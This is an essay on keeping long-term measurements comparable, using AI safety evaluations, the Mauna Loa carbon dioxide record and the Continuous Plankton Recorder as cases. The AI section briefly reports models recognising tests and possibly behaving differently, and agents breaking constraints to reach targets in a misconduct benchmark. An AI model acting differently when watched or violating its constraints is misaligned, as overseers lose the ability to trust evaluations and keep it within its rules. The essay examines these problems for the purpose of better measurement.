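# Keeping AI safety measurements comparable over many years

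## What makes measurements taken years apart comparable

AI safety evaluations test what a system can do, how well its protections hold and how it tends to behave. Developers run them before releasing a system, and governments and independent organisations run their own. Each result describes one system at one time, so finding out whether a danger is growing requires comparing results from different years. The comparison is valid only if both results came from the same measuring instrument, or if someone has measured the difference between the two instruments. Climate scientists, ecologists and official statisticians have worked on this problem for generations. The problem is newer in AI and in some ways harder, because a test can become outdated within a year or two and developers withdraw the models that produced the early scores.

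Suppose a model scores 60 out of 100 on a safety test where higher scores are better, and two years later its successor scores 75 on a revised version. The new model may be safer, but the testers may also have replaced questions, rewritten the software through which the model works, switched to a different AI model for grading the answers, or allowed more time for each task. The 15-point gain combines any change in the model's safety with the effects of these changes to the test, and it is impossible to tell from the two scores alone how much each contributed. If easier questions added 10 points and a more lenient grader added 8, the new model is 3 points worse than the old one.

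A change in the grader's instructions alone can shift a result by more than the 15 points in the example. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected six models' answers to 400 harmful requests and had a single AI model grade them under twelve differently worded sets of instructions, all with the same definition of harm. For one of the six, DeepSeek V3, the share of the same answers graded harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the wording. Zhang had no human grades to check against, so the experiment doesn't show which wording is right.

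Comparisons across a developer's successive models often involve several such changes at once. For example, *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) notes that in OpenAI's GPT-4 report, the number of worked examples in the prompt varied from test to test, and the model was made to reason step by step on only one test, in mathematics.

### Models, benchmarks and safety evaluations

An AI *model* is a computer program that has learned from data how to turn an input into an output. Large language models take in text and produce text or computer code. A model's learning is stored in its weights, which are numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed until the developer trains the model further. Successive releases in one developer's line are called *model generations*. A product name does not reliably identify which release is answering. The newsletter tairc points out in *Version Drift* that Google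 moves its "latest" labels to each new release, while OpenAI offers dated snapshots that a tester can specify.

A *benchmark* is a standardised test that uses a fixed set of tasks so that testers can compare systems. *Evaluation* is a broader term, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses for any systematic assessment of a system's performance, capabilities, vulnerability or possible effects. A safety evaluation is one whose result is relevant to harm.

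Capability tests measure what a model can do, such as finding a flaw in software. Safeguard tests measure how hard it is to get past the developer's protections, such as training to refuse dangerous requests. Testers attack the system, which is called red-teaming, and often report the share of attacks that succeed. Behaviour tests, also called propensity evaluations, measure how likely a model is to act in a certain way, such as breaking a rule to reach a target. A rise in score from 60 to 75 is therefore good news on a test of refusals but may be bad news on a test of hacking.

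How to keep conditions equal also depends on the kind of test. In capability testing, a prompt that suited the old model may hide what the new one can do. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), whose members are nine countries and the European Union, says in its guide *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* that answers should be graded the same way in every comparison. It allows more variation in prompts and settings, since a tester looking for the limit of a model's ability may have to adapt them to each model.

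An attack's measured success rate depends on how many times the tester tries it. If an attack works one time in ten, a tester who tries once per request will report a success rate of about 10%, and a tester who tries ten times and counts any success will report about 65%. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, liken this to comparing one treatment's three-year survival rate with another's two-year rate. Both rates may be accurate, but they measure different quantities, so adding more patients would not make them comparable.

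Behaviour tests are most affected by *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models now distinguish tests from real use more often than they did a year earlier. A later model may therefore score better because it is better at spotting tests. Testers cannot rule this out by reading what the model writes, since it may recognise a test without mentioning it.

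### The instrument and the thing measured

The *instrument* is everything that produces a measurement. For an AI test, that means the tasks, the prompts, the software that runs them and the scoring. The software may include a *scaffold*, which gives the model tools such as a web browser and lets it act in steps. The scoring may include a *judge model*, an AI model that scores the tested model's answers, as in Zhang's experiment. The *baseline* is the set of earlier measurements that testers compare later ones against.

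The software that runs a model and the provider's content filter are easily overlooked parts of the instrument. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, point out that identical weights can give different outputs when run on different software. In a task with many steps, one small divergence changes what the model sees next, and so everything after it. A content filter may also block a request before it reaches the model, and a scoring rule that checks only answers will record this as the model's failure.

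Whether the scaffold is part of the measuring instrument depends on what the tester wants to compare. Zhu and colleagues would hold the scaffold fixed, or at least matched, when comparing models. If the tester is comparing complete products, each developer's scaffold is part of what is being measured and may change freely. If a series starts by measuring models and gradually shifts to measuring products, its early results no longer serve as a baseline for the later ones, even if the test questions never changed.

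### An overlap run in numbers

An *overlap run* is a period or sample in which the old and new instruments measure the same things, so that testers can estimate the difference between them. Suppose one model scores 50 on the old version of the test and 54 on the new version. The model hasn't changed, so the 4-point difference comes from the change of test. In the opening case, adding those 4 points converts the older model's 60 to 64 on the new scale, which reduces the apparent rise from 15 points to 11.

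It helps to write this out. Let O(x) be the score of model x on the old version and N(x) its score on the new one, with A for the older model and B for its successor. Then

N(B) − O(A) = [N(B) − N(A)] + [N(A) − O(A)].

The difference N(B) − N(A) is the change from one model to the next, and N(A) − O(A) is the shift in the instrument. If model A still runs, testers can give it the new version and measure N(A) directly. If its developer has withdrawn it, they have to estimate the shift from another model C, which scored 50 on the old version and 54 on the new, and add the same 4 points to A's old score of 60. Because C scored lower than A, this correction assumes that the shift is the same for weak and strong models.

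There is often reason to doubt that a revision shifts every model's score by the same amount. If a revision only corrected the answer key for eight questions out of 100, which no model could get credit for before, a model able to solve half of all questions would gain about 4 points. One able to solve a tenth of them would gain less than 1, and one able to solve everything would gain 8. The average offset would be accurate only for the model in the middle.

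A real overlap run shows a messier pattern. Naphade and colleagues (2026), in *AIR-BENCH Live*, rewrote the prompts of a 2024 test of whether models refuse harmful requests, then scored 14 models on the old and the new English prompts with the same judge model. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the model always refuses, the new prompts lowered scores by 0.06 on average. Five of the models show how little that average conveys:

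| Model | 2024 prompts | New prompts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.69 | 0.49 | −0.20 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.81 | 0.62 | −0.19 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.74 | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.64 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The new prompts changed some models' scores more than others. Correcting DeepSeek V3.2's new score by the average change would have put it at 0.55 on the old scale, where it actually scored 0.69. Kimi K2 ranked ahead of Grok 4.3 on the old prompts but behind it on the new ones. GPT-5.5's score did not change because its provider's filter blocked every prompt before it reached the model, so harder prompts could make no difference. Zhang's rewording of the judge's instructions also had uneven effects, moving DeepSeek V3's score by 24.2 percentage points and GPT-4.1's by 2.1.

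Because of this sort of unevenness, Zhu and colleagues recommend that testers run the same several models through both versions, on the same tasks where possible. If the scores shift roughly uniformly and the models keep their ranking, testers may continue the results as one series with the versions marked. Otherwise, the new version starts a new series. By this rule, the two sets of prompts in *AIR-BENCH Live* make two series.

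An overlap run also has to be large enough, because a model's answers vary from one run to the next. In the worst case, where each of 100 answers is a coin toss, a score has a standard error of 5 points and the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 7. A 4-point shift seen once could easily be chance. Repeating each version twenty-five times would reduce the standard error of the difference to about 1.4 points, but would require 2,500 answers per version instead of 100.

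*Linking* means putting results from two different instruments on one scale. An overlap run links two versions of a test through the models that took both. Testers can also link versions through the questions, by keeping some of them, called *anchor items*, unchanged in successive editions. Such designs commonly use *item response theory*, a statistical model that estimates each question's difficulty and each test-taker's ability on one scale.

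### Three ways to continue a series

The simplest policy is never to change the instrument. The monitoring principles of the Global Climate Observing System (GCOS), which the World Meteorological Organization's congress adopted in full in 2003, call for keeping historically uninterrupted stations in operation. A thermometer can stay in the same field for a century, but an unchanged AI test loses its value in two ways. One is *contamination*, when test questions or answers enter a model's training and raise its score without raising the ability tested. The other is *saturation*, when the best models score so high that the test no longer tells them apart. Pillay (2024), in *AI Models Are Getting Smarter. New Tests Are Racing to Catch Up*, reports that the language test GLUE appeared in 2018 and was considered solved a year later, and that models matched human performance on its harder replacement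 within two years.

When an instrument has to change, operators can keep a series comparable by running the old and new instruments together for a time. The Global Climate Observing System (GCOS) asks operators to assess the effect of a change before making it, to run the old and new systems side by side for a suitable period, and to treat records of instruments and procedures as carefully as the data. Once operators have dismantled the old station, they can no longer compare it with the new one.

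Testers can also *backfill*, which means re-measuring old models, or recalculating old figures, with the new version of an instrument. A stored model is a file, so testers can run it years later if they still have access to it. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compares older and newer models from nine product families, using the same 40 scenarios and the same four judge models for all of them. Misconduct fell in five of the newer models and rose in four, and these differences cannot be due to a change of questions or judges. Backfill does not fix contamination, however, because a newer model may have trained on questions that were not yet public when the developer trained the older one.

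### Four questions for every series

All three methods cost money and somebody has to want them done, so the statistics are only part of the matter. Four questions apply to a carbon dioxide record as well as to an AI test:

1. Who pays, and for how long?
2. How do the keepers change the instrument, and what record do they leave of each version?
3. What protects the instrument from those it measures?
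4. Who gains from keeping the baseline?

Money matters most when one test replaces another, because an overlap run means paying for both at once. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu of the research institute Epoch AI told Pillay that the cost of running an evaluation could quickly reach $1,000 to $10,000 per model. Marius Hobbhahn, director of the safety organisation Apollo Research, said developers sometimes cover that cost, but not the far greater cost of building the test.

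The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends a version-numbering scheme for tests that distinguishes design changes from small adjustments and bug fixes, so that anyone can tell exactly which version of a test produced a result. In January 2026, the US standards agency NIST wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluation "are only beginning to emerge".

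Some testers keep their questions private because a developer that has seen them can train on them. Hobbhahn told Pillay that developers face perverse incentives over evaluations, since "the less issues they find, the better". Developers have a similar incentive not to check the baseline. A company whose new model appears to have gained 15 points has little reason to pay for the overlap run that would reduce the gain by 4 points.

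The cases were chosen to differ in how much the people or things measured can respond to measurement. Air at Mauna Loa in Hawaii, plankton in the sea and grass in an English meadow can't respond, so the long records of them show the problems of funding and changing instruments almost in isolation. Unemployment and price statistics affect the reputations of the governments that pay for them, and schools can teach to a national test. AI developers have a commercial interest in their scores and can train models directly on leaked questions. METR's time horizons for AI agents, the public coding test SWE-bench Verified and the private safety test AILuminate are three different attempts to measure AI under those conditions.

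## The carbon dioxide record at Mauna Loa

The geochemist Charles David Keeling began measuring carbon dioxide at the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii in 1958. His first reading was 313 parts per million (ppm). In 2025 the monthly average passed 430 ppm for the first time, according to the television station KVIA. Between those readings, the analysers and reference gases changed, and Keeling died in 2005, leaving the work to his son Ralph. Scientists can still attribute the rise of roughly 117 ppm to the air and not to the equipment, because Keeling calibrated his readings against reference gases of known carbon dioxide content and his successors have linked new reference gases to the earlier ones.

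Local variation had spoiled earlier attempts to measure carbon dioxide in the air. *Money for Keeling* (American Institute of Physics, 2024) describes a network of 15 Scandinavian stations whose readings swung from day to day, depending on whether the wind had crossed a forest or a factory. Keeling, then a young researcher in California, adapted a 1916 design for a manometer, a device that measures gas pressure, and found that his readings settled on one value in the wildest places he visited. The oceanographer Roger Revelle hired him to the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in San Diego to survey carbon dioxide around the world for the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58. Keeling recalled that one aim was to establish a baseline that somebody could check 10 or 20 years later.

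By 1960 Charles Keeling had two full years of Antarctic data and could report that carbon dioxide was rising. Ralph Keeling, quoted in Mongabay's *Scientists mark 50th Anniversary of the Keeling Curve* (2008), credits continuous measurement for this quick result. He argues that convincing evidence would have taken decades if scientists had measured carbon dioxide only as often as they survey the overturning circulation of the North Atlantic.

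### The chain of reference gases

A reading of 430 ppm means 430 molecules of carbon dioxide in every million molecules of air, not counting water vapour. Adding water vapour to air lowers the proportion of carbon dioxide without removing any. *How CO2 is Measured* (Tans and Thoning, 2008) gives the example of air that has 413 ppm when dry but only 400.6 ppm once water vapour makes up 3% of it.

The analyser at Mauna Loa measures how the air absorbs light. Staff convert its output into ppm by running gas from cylinders of known carbon dioxide content through it. The cylinders' values trace back to a reference scale that a US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) laboratory in Boulder, Colorado, maintains for the World Meteorological Organization (WMO).

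1. The laboratory keeps 19 cylinders of air, the primary standards, with carbon dioxide levels from about 247 to 791 ppm. Every two or three years the staff measure each one with a manometer.
2. Twice a year they compare the primary standards with a second set of cylinders, the secondary standards, which last three to five years. This spares the primaries, which lose gas each time anyone uses them.
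3. With the secondary standards they assign values to the tertiary standards, the cylinders that go out to observatories and to other laboratories around the world. They recall a cylinder when about a fifth of its gas is left, because its carbon dioxide level tends to drift at low pressure, and measure it again.
4. At Mauna Loa, about every two weeks, staff run five of these cylinders through the analyser and fit a curve that relates its output to the known values. Outside air flows in from the top of a 38-metre tower, through a cold trap that dries it. Once an hour the analyser switches to a reference gas for five minutes, so that staff can subtract any short-term drift.

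The manometer ties the whole chain to something other than another cylinder. Staff fill a glass vessel of about 6 litres with air from a primary standard and record the pressure and temperature. They then draw the air through traps cooled with liquid nitrogen, which freeze out the carbon dioxide, remove the water, and let the carbon dioxide turn back into gas in a vessel of about 7 millilitres, where they record pressure and temperature again. The number of molecules in a gas is proportional to pressure times volume divided by temperature, so the carbon dioxide fraction X is very nearly

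X = (P₂V₂ / T₂) ÷ (P₁V₁ / T₁),

where 1 stands for the air in the large vessel and 2 for the carbon dioxide in the small one. Minor corrections allow for the behaviour of real gases and for nitrous oxide, which freezes out too. The small vessel is what makes the method accurate. At 400 ppm, carbon dioxide contributes only 1/2,500 of the pressure in the large vessel, but in a space some 850 times smaller it exerts about a third of the original air pressure, which a good gauge can measure precisely.

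Every 11 hours, the analyser at Mauna Loa also measures a "target" gas. Staff know its carbon dioxide content but process the result as if they didn't, so a wrong result means there is a problem with the calibration. NOAA can publish the contents of each primary standard cylinder without affecting any reading, because air does not react to being measured.

Local air can distort the readings. Vents on the volcano emit carbon dioxide, and daytime winds carry up air from which plants lower on the island have removed some. NOAA therefore excludes from its background averages hours in which the readings vary too much, hours that differ too sharply from the hour before, and hours between 11 in the morning and 7 in the evening. In 2014 this left 3,323 of the year's 8,760 hours, or 38%. These rules are as much a part of the measurement as the analyser is, since a looser rule would produce a different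 average from the same air. NOAA flags the excluded hours and keeps their data, so later scientists can apply a new rule to the old years.

### What happens when the scale is revised

The scale consists of the values that NOAA assigns to its primary standards. Each version has a name, such as WMO CO2 X2007, in which X stands for mole fraction (the quantity given in ppm) and 2007 is the year of adoption. NOAA released the next version, X2019, on 8 February 2021.

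*Revision of the World Meteorological Organization Global Atmosphere Watch (WMO/GAW) CO2 calibration scale* (Hall, Crotwell and colleagues, 2021) describes two faults behind the change. The manometer's software had used a gas property for a temperature 10 degrees too high, which lowered results by about 0.03 ppm at 400 ppm. A little carbon dioxide had also gone unmeasured, most likely because it was lost into the rubber seals of the small vessel. After the laboratory corrected both faults and added newer measurements, the revised scale read 0.18 ppm higher at 400 ppm.

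That is a correction of 0.045%, or about one month's growth in atmospheric carbon dioxide. It makes no difference to the long-term rise, but it matters when comparing stations. Scientists locate the places that emit and absorb carbon dioxide partly from tiny differences between sites, and the WMO network aims for agreement within 0.1 ppm in the northern hemisphere and 0.05 ppm in the southern. If one laboratory adopted X2019 and its neighbour stayed on X2007, the gap between them could be mistaken for a real source of carbon dioxide. NOAA therefore tells laboratories to keep each record on one clearly named scale, and the WMO community recommended that they all convert within a year.

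Converting the record means recalculating it from the underlying measurements, not just adding 0.18 to every value. Hall and colleagues went back through the manometer files to 1996 and recovered and corrected 93% of the original results. They reassigned values to the primary standards, then the secondary standards, then every tertiary standard as far back as 1979, and then recalculated NOAA's atmospheric readings. Evaluators can't retest an AI model that its developer has withdrawn, and staff can't resample the air of 1985, but they still have the analyser's raw output and can convert it again with better values.

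For laboratories unable to do all this, Hall and colleagues offer a formula:

X2019 = 1.00079 × X2007 − 0.142 ppm.

The formula converts a value of 400 ppm to 400.17 ppm. For nearly 80% of the standards in the usual range, it comes within 0.03 ppm of a full recalculation, but in some years it is off by as much as 0.09 ppm for individual station records, which is almost the whole of the northern tolerance. Much of this error comes from one secondary standard that drifted by about 0.2 ppm in two years. The laboratory didn't allow for the drift, so it assigned wrong values to other cylinders in 2008 and 2009. The formula carries this mistake into the new scale, whereas a full recalculation removes it.

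There is good evidence that X2019 is more accurate than the old scale. The laboratory made separate standards by weighing pure carbon dioxide into air that contained none, and these agree with the new scale to within 0.03 ppm on average. An earlier comparison with the US standards agency NIST had shown a gap of 0.19 ppm, and on the new scale the average gap disappears. Some experiments suggested that the seals take up gas faster at first, which would make the correction too small by about 0.2 ppm. However, Hall and colleagues could not reproduce the conditions of a real measurement, and the weighed standards are evidence against an error that large.

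This history supports the Global Climate Observing System's principles on overlap and documentation. In 2016 the laboratory switched from infrared analysers to laser instruments for comparing cylinders, and ran both for about 12 months. The two systems disagreed by an amount that depended on the carbon dioxide level. Most of the disagreement disappeared when Hall and colleagues recalculated the results on the X2019 scale, so the error lay mainly in the values of the primary standards rather than in the way the older system handled gas. Without the overlap, the disagreement would have appeared in the record as a change in the air.

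NOAA's reference values were less well documented. Between 1993 and 2000 they were a changing mixture of Scripps measurements and NOAA's own, and NOAA neither named the versions nor kept a rigorous record of when it made each revision. Hall and colleagues now find it difficult to relate those scales to X2019, and data that nobody can fully recalculate carry an unknown bias. NOAA's atmospheric data from before about 1980 remain on the Scripps scale of the time. The reference gases then were also carbon dioxide in nitrogen, to which analysers respond differently than to carbon dioxide in air. The corrections for this were large and, according to NOAA's *Standard Reference Gases*, varied from one analyser to another and perhaps over time.

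So a reading from 1958 is comparable with one from 2026, but not to the second decimal place. The early readings are less certain and depend on the calibration chain that Scripps has maintained with its own manometer since 1956. This hardly matters for what most people want to know, which is how much carbon dioxide has risen, because an error of one part per million in 1958 would change the measured rise by less than 1%.

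### Two programmes on one mountain

Scripps and NOAA both measure carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa, using different analysers, different rules for selecting background air, and separately maintained scales. Even careful calibration can't reveal every fault, because air may gain or lose carbon dioxide on its way to the analyser, and measuring reference cylinders won't show this. A second team with separate equipment is likely to make different mistakes. Tans and Thoning compared the two programmes' monthly averages from 1974 to 2019 and found an average difference of 0.07 ppm.

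This agreement is impressive, but the two programmes were less independent than it suggests. Until 1995 Scripps was the WMO's central laboratory, and NOAA checked its own standards against the Scripps primaries about every three years. For the first two decades, the comparison therefore tested the analysers, the plumbing and the selection rules, but barely tested the scale. Tans and Thoning last updated their account in September 2020, five months before NOAA raised its scale by 0.18 ppm. Close agreement between the two programmes had not ruled out an error larger than the difference between them. Both calibrated by manometer, and the outside check came from a different method, weighing.

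Having two programmes also makes it harder to save money by merging them. When Scripps was short of funds in 2013, Jim Butler of NOAA explained that the agency could not simply take over Scripps's carbon dioxide stations, because the value of having two networks lies in their independence (*Uncertain Future for Iconic "Keeling Curve" CO2 Measurements*, Scientific American).

### The gaps of 1964 and 2022

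The first serious gap in the record, still visible in the curve, came in the spring of 1964, when the analyser on Mauna Loa broke down. By then Congress had cut the budgets of the science agencies, the Weather Bureau had stopped paying for research unrelated to forecasting, and Keeling had given up his continuous measurements in Antarctica. He used the breakdown to argue for a full-time technician.

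The second interruption began when Mauna Loa erupted on 28 November 2022 and lava cut the road and the power line to the observatory. NOAA had a temporary instrument running on Maunakea, the neighbouring volcano, by 8 December. Scripps followed on 14 December with an analyser nearly identical to its old one and processed the data with the same algorithms, according to Monroe's *Update on CO2 readings commencing at Maunakea*.

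The lava left no time to run analysers at both sites before the move, so Scripps planned to do so afterwards by keeping the Maunakea analyser running for at least a year after measurements resumed at Mauna Loa. It restarted the Mauna Loa analyser in March 2023. That May, Scripps recorded 423.83 ppm on Maunakea and 423.78 ppm on Mauna Loa, as Big Island Video News reported in *Broken Record CO2 Rise Again Reported From Mauna Loa* (2023).

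A difference of 0.05 ppm is reassuring, but one month of data is too little to show that the two sites agree all year. The Maunakea site is about 800 metres higher, and the seasonal rise and fall of carbon dioxide may not be in step at both altitudes. *Results from a Year of Continuous CO2 Records at Mauna Loa and Maunakea*, by Lueker, Walker and colleagues, uses more than a year of parallel data and reports differences that depend on season and altitude. Anyone who wants to fill the winter gap of 2022–23 with Maunakea readings can use the parallel data to estimate these differences.

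### Paying for a record that is never finished

The sums involved have always been small. In November 1958, when money from the International Geophysical Year was running out, the chemist Hans Suess asked Revelle to give Keeling about $10,000 that had been earmarked for Suess's own research. By the early 1960s the programme needed roughly $100,000 a year, and the National Science Foundation rescued it after the Weather Bureau's cuts. Keeling concluded in his 1998 autobiography that "environmental time-series programs have no particular priority in the funding world", a line Hawaiʻi Public Radio quotes in *Maunaloa research station, vital to global CO2 data, could close* (2025).

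The National Science Foundation had rescued the record, but it exists to fund new discoveries, and its officials soon told Keeling that they would not support "routine monitoring" indefinitely. In the 1970s someone asked him to separate the basic research in his programme from the routine part, so that another agency could take over the latter. He did not reply. At one point a programme manager demanded two discoveries a year from the record as a condition of further funding, according to *How the dismantling of NOAA threatens the Keeling Curve* (Morgan and Ralph Keeling, 2025).

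Any long record is hard to keep funded, even when the officials involved are sensible. If yearly readings scatter at random around a straight line, the uncertainty in the line's slope is roughly inversely proportional to the length of the record raised to the power 1.5. Going from 10 years to 20 cuts the uncertainty by nearly two thirds, whereas adding a 68th year to a record of 67 cuts it by about 2%. The whole record becomes more valuable as it grows, but each further year adds less. A funder comparing another year of readings with a proposal for something untried will therefore tend to prefer the new proposal, even though missed readings can't be recovered later.

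Legislators can react in the same way. The physicist Will Happer supports long-term measurements, although he thinks more carbon dioxide is good for the planet. He told the journalist Andrew Revkin, who quotes him in *A Vital Challenge*, that Congress responds to requests for such work by asking, "Aren't you finished yet?"

No single agency gained enough from the record to want sole charge of it. Morgan and Keeling, adapting a chart from Sundquist and Keeling's 2009 paper on the lessons of Mauna Loa, list eleven sources of support over the years, including the Weather Bureau, the Department of Energy, a research institute of the electricity industry, the oil company BP and the United Nations. Having many funders helped the programme survive when one withdrew, but it also let each agency argue that another should pay. In 1981 the National Science Foundation was ending its support just as the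 Reagan administration planned to cut off the Department of Energy's. The department's funding survived only after congressional hearings led by Al Gore.

For a while around 2010, Scripps received about $700,000 a year for its carbon dioxide programme from the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy combined. Then the foundation stopped paying, and by 2013 Ralph Keeling was running the programme on about $350,000, with fewer staff. A commercial partner, Earth Networks, placed a sensor at Mauna Loa to reduce his costs. In 2011 the company had announced a global network of 100 stations, but two years later it was operating 25 and had no significant customers for the data.

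An appeal to the public raised about $20,000, enough to keep some staff on the payroll during the shortfall. In September 2014 the philanthropists Eric and Wendy Schmidt gave $500,000 over five years, as Scientific American reported in *"Keeling Curve" CO2-Monitoring Project Draws a Decent Donation*. This was $100,000 a year, less than a third of what the programme had lost, and it was partly meant for working through a backlog of stored air samples. The American Institute of Physics estimates that all these struggles were over barely $200,000 a year, which is lower than Keeling's figures, but by either account the sum was strikingly small compared with the struggles over it.

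### The federal budgets for 2026 and 2027

In 2025 the Trump administration proposed a budget for 2026 that set funding for NOAA's climate research at $0, as the magazine Eos reported, and would have closed the Mauna Loa Observatory. Scripps depends on NOAA for an annual grant, for staff who collect air samples, and for the observatory itself. If the observatory closed, Scripps would have to either find other money to keep its instruments on the mountain or move them and accept a break in the record. The year of parallel readings on Maunakea would make such a break easier to estimate, at least for that site.

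The calibration chain was in danger too. Morgan and Keeling write that only Scripps and NOAA have ever served as the central laboratory for carbon dioxide, and that fewer than 30 people make sustained measurements of it. When the Weather Bureau withdrew in 1963, the National Science Foundation could step in, but Ralph Keeling told Hawaiʻi Public Radio that in 2025 the administration was seeking cuts at the foundation, NASA and NOAA all at once.

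Congress kept NOAA's research office open for 2026, but the administration again proposed abolishing it for 2027. It requested $4.4 billion for NOAA as a whole, $1.1 billion less than the year before, according to *Opening Statement of Chairman Scott Franklin*. *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* outlines the Senate Appropriations Committee's draft bill, which provides $6.2 billion. The bill again rejects abolishing the research office and keeps funding for most of its programmes level or slightly higher, according to Gerard (2026) in *Senate releases draft of bill*. In mid-November 2026, the bill still needed the approval of both houses and the president's signature.

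The Ocean Observatories Initiative, a network of instruments that monitors the sea, came closer to disappearing. Its large budget made it no more secure than the much cheaper Keeling Curve. The project cost $386 million, which would fund the Scripps carbon dioxide programme at $700,000 a year for more than five centuries. In June 2026 the National Science Foundation was dismantling the network and lawmakers were demanding a halt, according to *Lawmakers fight to stop the Trump administration's dismantling of a $386M ocean observatory project* (Hammerschlag, 2026). Two weeks later Congress had rescued it, according to *One federal research network got a reprieve. Others may not* (Mulkey, 2026).

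## The Continuous Plankton Recorder and the Park Grass experiment

Keeling could check his analyser against cylinders of known carbon dioxide content, but marine biologists have no such standard for plankton, the drifting plants and animals of the sea, because nobody knows how many are in a given stretch of water. The operators of the Continuous Plankton Recorder survey have kept their record comparable by changing their method as little as possible since 1931. The scientists who run Park Grass, an English hay meadow experiment that began in 1856, have also stored dried samples that their successors can measure again.

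### A band of silk behind a cargo ship

The zoologist Alister Hardy joined the British fisheries laboratory at Lowestoft in 1921 to study what herring eat. He took the first recorder on an Antarctic expedition in 1925–27, and regular tows across the North Sea began in 1931. The recorder has a metal body about a metre long and weighs 85 kg, according to the CPR Survey's *The Continuous Plankton Recorder Survey* (2023). Merchant ships tow it 5 to 10 metres below the surface on their ordinary routes, and their crews launch and recover it without a scientist on board.

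Seawater enters through an opening 1.27 cm square and passes through a band of silk with a mesh of 270 micrometres. The flow also turns a propeller that winds the silk forward in proportion to the distance travelled, whatever the ship's speed. Four metres of silk cover 400 nautical miles (Reid, 2001, *Climate change and the Continuous Plankton Recorder survey*). A second band of silk covers the catch, and both bands wind into a tank of preservative.

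In the laboratory, staff cut the silk into pieces that each represent 10 nautical miles, or 18,520 metres. In theory each piece has filtered

0.0127 m × 0.0127 m × 18,520 m ≈ 3 m³

of seawater. An analyst first compares the silk with a standard colour card and gives it one of four grades, from colourless to deep green, as a rough measure of plant plankton. Then the counting starts. The rules fix how many microscope fields the analyst examines for plant cells and what path to follow across the silk for small animals. The analyst counts larger animals over the whole piece.

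Grading by eye is crude, but Reid had more than 20,000 samples collected over 50 years in the central North Sea, and they show clear changes in the length of the growing season. The grades are much less reliable as a measure of how much plant plankton is in the water at any one time.

### Why the operators kept an imperfect method

*The Status of Plankton Populations in the Northwest European Shelf Seas* (Gamble, Hays and Hunt, 1993) reports that Hardy and his successors knew the method's main limits from the start and concentrated on doing everything consistently. The recorder samples only one layer of the sea. It damages or destroys jellyfish and other fragile animals, catches too few large ones such as krill, and lets many small ones through the mesh.

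Dippner and Krause (2013, *Continuous Plankton Recorder Underestimates Zooplankton Abundance*) compared the recorder with other samplers in the North Sea and found that it undercounted animal plankton by a factor of 25 in winter and early spring. They concluded that the undercount had serious implications for estimates of total plankton mass and for ecosystem models.

Owens, Hosie and colleagues (2013), in *All plankton sampling systems underestimate abundance*, replied that the comparison covered only 43 days and used nets with a finer mesh, which would catch more animals anyway. Most of them worked for plankton recorder surveys, so they had an interest in the answer, but they could cite much longer comparisons. Sonia Batten, a co-author of the reply, had also co-written two studies comparing the recorder's data with net catches, one over 27 years in the North Sea and the other over 11 years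 in the English Channel. The nets caught substantially more, but the seasonal cycles and long-term trends were similar. In the Southern Ocean, catches from the recorder and a net with the same mesh did not differ significantly for 22 of 30 kinds of plankton, although the two sets of samples were taken several weeks apart.

An undercount doesn't distort a trend if the recorder always catches the same proportion of animals. Suppose it catches one in 25. If the number in the sea doubles, so does the catch. But if the recorder starts catching one in 20, the catch rises by 25% even if the number in the sea stays the same. Owens and colleagues argue that an unchanging method has constant errors. This is the weakest part of their case, because an unchanged machine can still work differently when conditions change.

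*CPR sampling* (Jonas, Flinkman and colleagues, 2003) points out that towing speed rose steadily as ships became faster, even though the machine itself changed little. In the late 1970s the survey began fitting a new tail. Recorders with this tail ran at a depth of about 7 metres, while users of the data had assumed 10. Their depth varied between 2 and 14 metres but did not depend on speed between 8 and 16 knots, which removes one worry about faster ships.

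Clogging is harder to dismiss. Gamble and colleagues write that dense plankton must block the mesh in spring and summer, and in some trials they measured only about half the expected flow of water. If the mesh clogs most when plankton is most abundant, the recorder will undercount plankton at its peaks, and no single correction factor will correct the error.

The survey has responded to such faults by measuring them and adding instruments while keeping the silk. In 2020 it began developing the iCPR, a module that fits inside a traditional recorder and draws its power from the flow of water. Sensors record depth, temperature, salinity and chlorophyll, and a camera takes hundreds of thousands of pictures per tow. It photographs organisms from 10 to 200 micrometres, most of which are small enough to pass through the mesh. If the camera fails or proves misleading, the survey still has its silk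 sample.

The operators are reluctant to change even their pencils. When the ones they used to label silks went out of production, they spent two years testing replacements, which crumbled, scratched or smudged. They eventually bought up old stock from the 1920s, according to the CPR Survey's *A 1920's Unlikely Hero for Cutting-Edge Marine Research* (2026).

### The crisis of 1988 and the present funders

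The survey almost closed in 1988, when its main funder withdrew. Gamble and colleagues credit its survival to an international effort in which the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea, an intergovernmental body that coordinates marine research, played a major part. A dedicated charity, the Sir Alister Hardy Foundation for Ocean Science, took over the survey. According to SeaDataNet's *European Directory of Marine Organisations*, a major part of the foundation's remit was to maintain the integrity of the plankton database. Between 1991 and 1993 it received money from agencies in Britain, Canada, France, Iceland, the Netherlands and the United States, and from the European Commission and a United Nations body.

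The rescue came too late to prevent a gap in the north-west Atlantic, where sampling had lapsed for lack of money and resumed only in 1991, so the survey missed the years in which Canada's cod stocks collapsed. Reid found far fewer young copepods, small crustaceans that larval cod eat, after the gap than before it. He thought this loss of food was probably a major factor in the decline of cod recruitment, the number of young fish joining the stock. Without samples from the 1980s, this record can't show whether the copepods declined first.

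Several funders shared the cost, but some were more important than others. In 1997, a minister told Parliament that two British ministries paid about 40% of the core survey's costs (Hansard, *plankton recording*). In 2018 the foundation merged with the Marine Biological Association, a learned society in Plymouth, which now runs the survey. Its 2023 booklet lists 19 funders, and shipping companies also tow the recorders voluntarily.

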